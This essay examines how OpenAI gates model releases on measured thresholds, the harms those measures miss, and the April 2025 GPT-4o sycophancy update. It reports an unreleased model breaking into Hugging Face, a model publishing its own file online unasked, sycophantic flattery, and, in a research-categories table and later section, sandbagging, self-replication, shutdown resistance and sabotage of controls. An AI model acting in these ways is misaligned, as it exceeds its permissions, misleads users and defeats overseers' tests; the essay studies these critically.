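# AI release gates based on measured thresholds, the harms they cannot measure, and the exceptions made to them

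## How a measured threshold decides a release

Companies that build large AI models test each new one before releasing it to the public, and some specify in writing beforehand which test results would delay the release. A release gate is the point at which someone compares the results with those conditions and decides whether to release the model. A company can also apply a gate before giving its own staff access, since a capable model can do damage on an internal network too.

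At a release gate, people compare a metric with a threshold. The metric is a quantity that testers obtain by a fixed procedure, such as the percentage of laboratory questions a model answers correctly. The threshold is the value of that metric, chosen before the test, at which the decision changes. Testers can rarely measure the harm itself before launch. They can't, for example, wait for someone to build a biological weapon to find out whether a model helps. They therefore measure a proxy, something observable that they expect to rise and fall with the harm. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tests whether a model can supply sensitive information at five stages of making a biological weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), including how to troubleshoot the laboratory work. The gate is only as good as the link between high scores on such questions and actual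 attacks.

Some evaluations are blocking, meaning a bad result stops the release, while others are only recorded. A model that passes can still be dangerous, so a person or a committee has to decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once every safeguard is in place.

### OpenAI's gate, step by step

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) describes a gate in detail, from the first test to the final decision. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It is also limited to the three areas of capability that meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

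For each area, OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, levels of ability at which it must add safeguards. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. A model at the Critical level opens a new route with no ready precedent. In biology, High means that the model meaningfully helps a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. Critical includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Both thresholds are defined in words, and no test measures them directly.

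OpenAI applies the procedure to every frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) that it plans to deploy externally. It also applies it to agents that substantially extend what its systems can do, even if only staff use them, and to significant changes in how customers can use an existing model. An incremental update is exempt unless the model's capabilities have grown unexpectedly. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decides doubtful cases.

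The first step is a set of automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. The testers try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker would. They use its highest settings, a variant that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

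Staff then compile the scores, with any observations that affect how to read them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. If the group finds that the model has crossed a capability threshold, it recommends safeguards. If the scores stayed under their indicative thresholds, it may find that the model has not crossed one and recommend nothing further. It can also ask for a deep dive, which may be red teaming by human experts who deliberately try to make the model do harm, laboratory studies, or tests by an outside organisation. OpenAI describes the finding as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

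For a model at High, a second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways severe harm could occur in that particular deployment, matches each with safeguards, gives evidence of how well those safeguards work, and estimates the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group may then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more restricted release.

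The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation; in OpenAI's wording, the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

A score over the indicative threshold sends the model to a committee, so the automated tests in this procedure are not blocking evaluations in the strict sense. A later rule blocks the release by barring OpenAI from deploying a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. People decide when the safeguards meet that standard.

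In July 2026, OpenAI treated all three models of its GPT-5.6 family as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and found none of them High in self-improvement, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The two stronger models, Sol and Terra, could find software vulnerabilities and produce parts of working attacks but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target unaided, so OpenAI placed them below Critical. OpenAI released each model with safeguards fitted to it.

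### Which version is in force

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "will evolve" the framework, but gave neither a new text nor a date. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the change to preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity, and to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face during testing, and that nobody was monitoring it because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

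Version 2 of OpenAI's framework seems to be still in force, even though OpenAI wrote in it that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. No third version appears to have come out by the start of December 2026. OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September under the existing framework, and its *Path to Astra* links to the announcement of April 2025. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards by stage, from sealed-off test environments during research to protection against misuse after launch, but it describes practice and does not appear to replace the framework.

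A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. It sets a lower bar for serious harm (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident) and commits OpenAI to write down why it finds a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. In the accompanying post, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, so the companion does not replace it.

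### Thresholds for models and thresholds for safeguards

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while an efficacy threshold concerns how well a safeguard works. When a model exceeds a capability threshold, the company takes on new duties, and a safeguard that exceeds its efficacy threshold helps the company meet them.

OpenAI's first framework assessed a model's capability and its safeguards together. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) reported that the framework had four risk levels and that OpenAI could deploy only a model that scored "medium" or below after mitigation. In version 2, OpenAI dropped what it now calls the "flawed approach" of rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model. One flaw is that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a weapons test because it refuses, so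 its low score shows little about its capability. Anyone who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusals, can still use the full capability.

Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI measures the capability with refusals removed and assesses the safeguards separately. For each safeguard, staff are supposed to choose how to measure its efficacy and what threshold it must meet. The framework's examples include how reliably monitors detect misuse, how long it takes to fix a new jailbreak, and how many accounts a red-teamer can open without detection.

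The framework contains no values for any of these. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged version 2 clearly better than its predecessor, but objected that the sections on safeguards contain almost nothing about the level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". That reading seems fair. OpenAI may set demanding numbers internally for each launch, but a reader of the framework cannot find out how often a monitor may miss an attack before the Safety Advisory Group would call it inadequate.

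### All-must-pass and weighted scoring

A gate with several metrics needs a rule for combining them. In a hypothetical example, a company scores each model from 0 to 100 on three safety metrics, where higher is safer, and sets the pass mark at 80.

| Metric | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to help with weapons | 98 | 82 |
| Resists jailbreaks | 96 | 81 |
| Stays inside its permitted network | 55 | 83 |
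| Average | 83 | 82 |

If every metric must pass, the gate blocks model A, because its score of 55 on the network test is under 80, and lets model B through. If the company instead requires a plain average of 80, both models pass and A comes out ahead, because its surplus of 34 points on refusals and jailbreaks outweighs its shortfall of 25 on the network test. But that surplus doesn't make up for the shortfall, because good refusals do nothing to stop a model from breaking out of its network.

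Giving a test more weight only partly solves the problem. If the network test has weight w and the other two tests split the rest evenly, model A scores 97 − 42w, which falls below 80 once w exceeds about 0.40. A model that scored 79 on the network test and 100 on the other two would still pass unless w were above 0.95, and the company cannot give each of three metrics a weight of 0.95. Any weighted score implies a rate at which safety of one kind offsets danger of another, whether or not anyone meant to set one.

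The all-must-pass rule also blocks more harmless models as the number of tests grows. If each test wrongly fails a harmless model 5 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, three tests block about 14 per cent of harmless models and twenty tests block about 64 per cent. Averaging the results smooths out this noise. The risk of false failures is a reason to keep the number of blocking metrics small and their quality high, and perhaps to repeat a failed test before acting on it.

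OpenAI's framework is closer to an all-must-pass rule. GPT-5.6's rating below High in self-improvement did not offset its results in cybersecurity. OpenAI's safeguards must address every plausible known route to severe harm, but the company may address each route in one or more of several ways. Against malicious users, it can show that they cannot extract the capability, that monitors will stop them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Within a single area, though, the Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence together, so a strong result can outweigh a weak one.

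### The two ways a gate can be wrong

A gate can pass a harmful model or block a harmless one. OpenAI says it aims for "high precision and high recall" in its capability tests, the standard measures of these two errors. Recall is the share of harmful models that the test flags, and precision is the share of flagged models that are harmful.

If ten of a hundred models have really crossed a capability threshold, and a test flags twelve models, eight of them correctly, its recall is 8/10, or 80 per cent, and its precision is 8/12, or 67 per cent. The test misses two dangerous models, and four harmless ones are held up. If the company lowers the score that triggers a flag, the test might flag twenty-five models, including all ten dangerous ones. Recall would rise to 100 per cent, but precision would fall to 40 per cent, with fifteen harmless models held up. Changing that score reduces one kind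 of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better metric.

Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. In OpenAI's procedure, a false alarm at the capability stage means extra safeguards and some delay, but not necessarily a cancelled launch, whereas a miss means a dangerous model is released without those safeguards. That favours a low threshold, and OpenAI has at times acted on this reasoning. It treated gpt-5-thinking, a version of its GPT-5 model, as High in biology, although it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Under its August 2026 monitoring rules, OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

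Many tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but not that it has reached one. A model that fails at simple, well-documented attacks is very unlikely to manage novel ones, but success at the simple attacks does not show that it can. OpenAI makes this point about some of its own evaluations, and adds that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. A poor score is not conclusive either, since it may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough to draw the ability out.

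### The case for fixing thresholds in advance

By the time test results arrive, a company has usually spent a great deal on the model and may have set a launch date. If it chooses the threshold then, it can pick one the model meets, and the people choosing may sincerely believe they are being reasonable. If the threshold was set months earlier, leadership can still release a model that doesn't meet it, but only by changing or breaking a written rule, which leaves a record.

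The written rule also lets other people check whether OpenAI followed it. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations of the framework. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for deploying.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) argues that developers should have to prove their safeguards are sufficient before moving past each capability threshold, and that the standards should be the same for all developers so that more careful ones do not fall behind competitors. The company writes that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to anything comparable.

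These advantages depend on numbers that outsiders can obtain, and version 2 offers few. It contains no scores for the indicative thresholds, and the final finding is a judgement. An outsider can see that OpenAI had a procedure, but would struggle to show that it had applied a threshold loosely. Perplexity, the metric that OpenAI now favours as a basis for shared thresholds, has a similar problem. It measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better. OpenAI calls it its closest approximation of "model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step, according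 to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on the news site TechCrunch. The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, and third parties cannot verify them.

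## Harms that have no measurable proxy

A threshold-based gate can respond to a harm only if someone has found a measurable proxy for it. The gate fails in different ways depending on whether the developer has a good measure, has a misleading one, has none at all, or does not know that there is anything to measure.

### Four situations that are easy to confuse

Cyberattacks are the harm that comes closest to being measured well, because the test is very similar to a real attack. A tester can ask a model to find an unknown flaw in a piece of software, then run the attack it writes to see whether it works. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it claimed that, given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That claim can be checked with this kind of test. But the test measures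 only what the model can do, and how much damage criminals would do with it remains a guess.

A proxy for a harm is invalid when it does not rise and fall with the harm. Suppose a company tries to measure how often its chatbot misleads people by asking users after each conversation whether the chatbot lied or made things up. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports answers to that question from people who had just discussed British policy by text with an AI system or another person. Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of the other party's claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A chatbot could therefore do well in the company's survey while making many false claims.

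Some harms are easy to identify but have no accepted measurement. For OpenAI, one of these is help with building nuclear weapons. Governments keep much of the necessary expertise secret, and OpenAI considers it impossible to study the subject fully outside a classified setting. The company can test whether its models refuse such requests, but it can't fully test how much they would help if they didn't refuse.

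An unforeseen harm has no measurable proxy because nobody has looked for one. Documented examples are hard to find, since a harm stops being unforeseen once someone writes it down. Some of the best candidates are in the six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour that OpenAI released in September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes one in which a user asked an unreleased model for a list of lakes above a certain size. The model worked out the right answer with a program, but its instructions called for a citation from the web, so it uploaded its own file to the internet in order to cite it, without asking the user first. Presumably nobody had written a test for this behaviour. If the file had been confidential, the upload could have leaked it, and a reader who followed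 the citation might have mistaken the model's own output for an independent source.

A harm can surprise a developer that had already foreseen it. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, Jakub Pachocki said that with AI "you should expect the unexpected", as Constantin reports. But OpenAI had been tracking both cybersecurity and model autonomy since its first framework, in December 2023, and had misjudged how capable this model was.

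The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. An invalid proxy is arguably worse than none, since the model passes the gate and people believe they have checked for the harm. The company needs to compare the proxy with the harm and replace the proxy if the two diverge. With an unmeasured harm, people at least know what the gate misses, and they can try to build a test or decide without one. Nobody can choose a test for an unforeseen harm, so someone has to search for problems without knowing what form they will take. Harms also move from one of these situations to another. Now that the lake incident has been described, OpenAI could start testing for it.

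### Harms that no single conversation contains

Many safety tests score one conversation or task at a time, and some harms are too spread out to detect that way. For example, a chatbot might lean slightly towards one party when people ask about an election. Any single transcript could pass for fair comment, and the lean would show only in a comparison of thousands of transcripts. Any effect would be on the vote. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related worry that companies which build persuasive models could tilt political contests by deciding which positions the models will argue for. Companies could do this even if everyone had equal access to the models, and without any conversation containing a false statement.

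Other harms take months to measure. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people in their experiments, and 2,782 rated their views again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI systems had moved those views by 12.9 percentage points on the day, but only 1.9 points remained. For human persuaders the effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A test on the day would have greatly overstated the long-term effect of one conversation.

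It might also understate the effect of daily use, because the experiments did not show whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or compound it. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of truth, became a public problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. Its effects may compound over a year of flattering answers, even though a single one probably does little.

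Detecting small lasting effects takes many participants and months of follow-up. If we assume, for illustration, that people's views have a standard deviation of 25 points, a simple comparison of two groups needs about 60 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 12.9 points at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a shift of 1.9 points takes about 2,700 in each, all of whom must come back months later. A ten-month follow-up does not fit OpenAI's release schedule. The company wrote in 2025 that it could deploy better models "more often than ever", and it adopted automated tests partly to keep up.

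### Whether a test measures what it claims to

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. The idea of construct validity comes from psychological testing, where it applies to traits such as personality that nobody can verify directly. To make a phenomenon measurable, benchmark designers choose a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. If the problems were in a model's training data, its score may go up without any improvement in its reasoning.

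A test of weapons knowledge could be invalid in several ways. Its questions might skip an important stage of the work, which is a failure of content validity. A model might lose marks for formatting its answers badly, so the score partly reflects formatting as well as knowledge, which is a failure of discriminant validity. The scores might also fail to predict what happens when people use the model, which is a failure of predictive validity. A reliable test can still have any of these problems. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to cover.

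Predictive validity is especially hard to establish for catastrophic harms. To find out whether models with high scores lead to more biological attacks, researchers would need data from attacks they hope to prevent. So even the best proxies for these harms depend on expert argument about how an attack would happen.

Bean and colleagues also reviewed how well published benchmarks meet these standards. They started with 46,114 papers presented at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, mostly between 2018 and 2024, and selected 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and language models. An AI model screened out the clearly irrelevant papers, which left 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers read those, kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

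Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 78 per cent defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions to be contested. Benchmarks of alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend) often had this problem because they targeted notions such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of papers used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4 per cent offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. In 27 per cent, the designers chose at least some of the test questions because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The numbers in those questions were chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score is little evidence of how a model handles larger numbers.

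Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Leaving these out would be a serious problem at a release gate. If a model can answer 80 per cent of all possible questions of some kind, its score on a random sample of 200 will usually fall between about 74 and 86 per cent, so whether it passes a threshold of 80 per cent depends on chance.

The review covers only peer-reviewed conference papers, so it leaves out the tests that companies build and run themselves, which are the ones a company is likely to use at its release gate. When two of its reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review doesn't show that OpenAI's biology tests are poor, and they may be much better than the average academic benchmark, since domain experts wrote them and laboratory studies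 can check them. But if peer reviewers at leading conferences routinely accepted benchmarks without evidence of validity, a company's unreviewed tests shouldn't be assumed valid. *EvalSafetyGap* also cites a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that found nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking, including misaligned incentives and the risk that developers game the tests.

### Measurability as an entry condition

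Whether a harm has a good measure also affects whether OpenAI's gate considers it at all. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category, with thresholds and tests before each covered release, only if the risk meets five criteria, which it drew partly from a framework by Meta, the owner of Facebook:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal route by which frontier AI would enable severe harm.
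- **Measurable:** OpenAI "can construct or adopt" tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the route could lead to harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

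A risk has to meet all five criteria. Four concern the danger itself, but measurability depends on the state of testing science, so a danger could meet the other four and stay off the list because nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI's wording softens this a little by allowing for tests that don't exist yet, as long as the company could build them. But a test must track the harm closely, and Bean and colleagues' findings suggest that this standard is hard to meet.

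Under the fifth criterion, a harm that builds up over months qualifies only if nobody could remedy it. The criterion therefore excludes slow harms that people could remedy in principle, even when nobody would notice them in time to act because nobody is measuring them.

OpenAI puts some capabilities that do not meet the criteria on a second list, its Research Categories. Some need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others would not directly cause severe harm but could undermine the safeguards against other harms.

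| Research Category | What the model could do | OpenAI's potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, enough for a severe attack, without human direction | If the model is High or Critical in a tracked area, require a report on safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently in tests from how it performs in real use | Find a way of testing that overcomes this, or assume a cautious upper bound |
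| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers or sabotage the controls on it | If the model is High or Critical in a tracked area, require safeguards that withstand this |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone create a nuclear or radiological threat | Heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government |

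For each of these, OpenAI commits to working out how the harm could happen, improving the measurements and publishing summaries where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results periodically. But OpenAI has set no High or Critical threshold for any of them, so a bad result would not block a release the way a High rating in biology does until safeguards are ready. Two of the responses apply only when the model has already crossed a threshold in a tracked area.

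OpenAI's first framework tracked some of these capabilities under a single category, autonomy. In 2025 OpenAI split that category, kept self-improvement on the tracked list, and moved the rest to its research categories because its account of how they would cause harm was not mature enough. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks, citing the secrecy of the expertise and physical barriers such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. Those barriers are a good reason to think the risk is lower, but the secrecy only makes the risk harder for OpenAI to assess.

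Sandbagging deserves more attention than its place on the second list suggests. A model that deliberately does badly can invalidate a biology or cybersecurity test, and its scores may stay under the thresholds that would have prompted a closer look. The validity of tests for the tracked categories therefore depends partly on whether models sandbag, and sandbagging is not a tracked category.

### Persuasion as a test case

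OpenAI's first framework had a category for persuasion, and version 2 does not. To explain the removal, OpenAI wrote that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not cite difficulty of measurement as a reason. It also did not specify which of the five criteria persuasion fails, though the mention of severe harm suggests severity. OpenAI did not make persuasion a Research Category either.

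To deal with persuasion, OpenAI now bans the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigates misuse such as covert influence operations, and sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. One is human agency, under which models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI conceded that its models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

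The subject returned under another name in May 2026, when OpenAI listed "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks in its Frontier Governance Framework, the companion document on legal compliance. OpenAI defines this as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. For the other three risks, which are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model, it estimates the severity and probability of harm and describes three tiers of capability, although it calls most of the tiers for loss of control exploratory. It sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, says it is "still in the early stages of developing an approach" to assessing it, and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

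That preference makes sense for organised campaigns, because the evidence of an influence operation is often a pattern across many accounts, which does not exist until people are using the model. But monitoring can find a problem only after the model has reached the public, and it also needs a measure, because somebody has to decide what counts as manipulation in millions of conversations. The same document bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. Without tiers for manipulation, it is hard to see what would exceed those levels.

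Testing persuasion before release is clearly possible, at least in part. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI. In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved people 13.9 points further than the control conversation did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points further, and 9.7 after coaching on the AI that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average donation by about 21p over the control, and talking with a professional canvasser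 raised it by about 7p.

The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive than the coached debaters because they wrote more and faster. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, their lead disappeared, and the number of checkable claims they made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

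These experiments measure the ability to persuade, which does not by itself establish harm. Most people would not consider a larger donation to Save the Children harmful, for example. The participants were also paid volunteers whose conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and people may give a chatbot less attention in ordinary life. Hackenburg and colleagues note that reach may matter more than persuasiveness, and that AI could leave people better informed if its claims are accurate.

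OpenAI's biology tests also measure an ability, so this gap alone can't disqualify persuasion. But few people have an innocent reason to want step-by-step help with a known biological weapon, whereas the skill that makes a lie convincing also raises money for children and might talk someone out of a conspiracy theory. A threshold on persuasiveness alone would flag many useful models, so it would have low precision as a test for harm. A better proxy might be how far a model can move people with claims it has made up, or how often it argues for a position when the user only asked for information. Both are closer to manipulation, but they would still miss the effect on a whole electorate.

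Persuasive ability is therefore measured fairly well, but the harm linked to it is not. Persuasion might meet the "net new" criterion, since AI offers expert persuasion at a scale and cost that nobody could reach in 2021. It fits the severity criterion less well, because a distorted election has no obvious equivalent in deaths or dollars, and it is hard to classify as instantaneous. OpenAI applied its own criteria defensibly, but under them a model could seriously damage a democracy without triggering the gate.

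### The case for a short list

The best defence of OpenAI's approach is that a gate meant to track every harm would end up enforcing nothing. OpenAI makes this case briefly, explaining that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. Statistics support the defence, because false failures become more common as a company adds blocking tests. Staff who see that most alarms are false will learn to override them, including the real ones. When a launch date is close, people can also argue over whether a requirement that nobody can measure has been met, and those who want to launch may well prevail.

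OpenAI's record gives the defence some support. Cybersecurity was on the short list and had tests, and the company designated Astra as Critical and required stronger safeguards before releasing it. Harmful manipulation is on the longer list in the Frontier Governance Framework, but so far OpenAI has only defined it and said that the method is at an early stage. Listing the harm has not constrained releases, though it led OpenAI to admit publicly that it lacks a method, which regulators can follow up.

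But the argument applies only to tests that can block a release. A company can study a harm, publish its findings and review them on a schedule without adding false alarms, as OpenAI already does for its Research Categories. It could have added persuasion to them in 2025. Leaving persuasion off both lists also weakens the incentive to measure it, because a company that builds a good test of manipulation creates another test that its models could fail. OpenAI wrote that it would continue to study its models' persuasive and relational capabilities, including their effect on emotional well-being, so the work may go ahead anyway, but the framework doesn't require the Safety Advisory Group to review it.

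## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, although some of its testers had said that something seemed wrong with it. The update caused ChatGPT to flatter its users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that models should not be sycophantic, but it did not test for sycophancy before launch.

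The fullest account of the launch is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. OpenAI wrote it under heavy public criticism, and employees later told reporters a somewhat different story.

### How OpenAI built and checked the update

OpenAI updates the models in ChatGPT by testing many small changes to their training separately, then combining them into one new model. The last stage of training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

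For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The finished model then went through four kinds of checks. One was an A/B test, in which a company gives some users a new version and compares their reactions with those of users who have the old one.

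| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Blocking? | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test questions on maths, coding, chat performance, personality and usefulness | Not described as blocking | "Generally looked good" |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model comes across to experienced staff in conversation | Not described as blocking | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
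| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes | No scores published, but presumably a pass |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Not described as blocking | Users seemed to like the model |

The evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered deliberate misuse. A sycophantic model harms users who trust it, so it could easily pass these evaluations. OpenAI was also extending its tests of hallucination (making things up) and deception, but it used them mainly to track progress rather than to block launches.

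The Preparedness Framework would not have helped either, because it exempts most incremental updates and has no category for sycophancy.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but according to the company nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. Some testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update that scored well and that test users liked, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and now says this was the wrong call.

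*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives a less flattering account of the update. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some speaking with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

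A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH felt off. HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. Both could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal testing. The article gives no date for the channel, but the order of events in it suggests that the channel opened before the launch. If so, staff had already identified the problem correctly, and "slightly off" understates what the decision-makers could have known.

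Neither account identifies who approved the release. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technologists at US government agencies, lists this as an open question, along with the score the update needed to pass. The brief argues that OpenAI released the update prematurely, and cites a Financial Times report that the company had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. The report is circumstantial evidence of haste. More time for the existing safety tests would probably have made little difference, since none of them measured sycophancy. A longer A/B test, however, might have shown users tiring of the flattery.

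Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is more sympathetic. He estimates that OpenAI had roughly hundreds of signals to check, and many of them suggested that the new model was better. Researchers are used to trusting measurements over gut feeling. Lambert adds that models often seem weird during development, and that it can be very hard to work out what is off.

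If he is right about that, the case is weaker evidence for the testers' judgement than it first appears. Suppose one update in ten is harmful and testers object to every harmful one. If they also object to half of the harmless ones, only about 18 per cent of their objections are correct. If they object to just 5 per cent of the harmless ones, about 69 per cent are. OpenAI has not published how often testers thought a model was off when it turned out to be harmless, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. Hindsight also makes a vague remark look like a clear warning, and companies don't write post-mortems about launches that went well.

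This one case still shows that a model can pass every blocking evaluation and do something its developer had told it in writing not to do. The evidence is OpenAI's own admission, which the company had little reason to invent.

### Why user approval was a misleading signal

User approval was worse than an uninformative measure of sycophancy, because people often prefer answers that agree with them, and so sycophancy raised the score. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 Anthropic study, which found that models trained on human preferences often favoured convincingly written sycophantic answers over accurate ones.

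In a hypothetical example, one candidate update in ten is sycophantic. Sycophantic candidates win their A/B tests 80 per cent of the time, and the others win 50 per cent of the time. About 15 per cent of the winners are sycophantic (0.08 out of 0.53), so a company that releases only winners releases a higher proportion of sycophantic models than one that ignores the test. The test may still be worth running because it also picks out more useful models, but a good result is not evidence that a model isn't sycophantic.

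Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidates makes this worse, because the top scorer has likely gained from everything that raises approval, including flattery. HH was the top scorer in its group.

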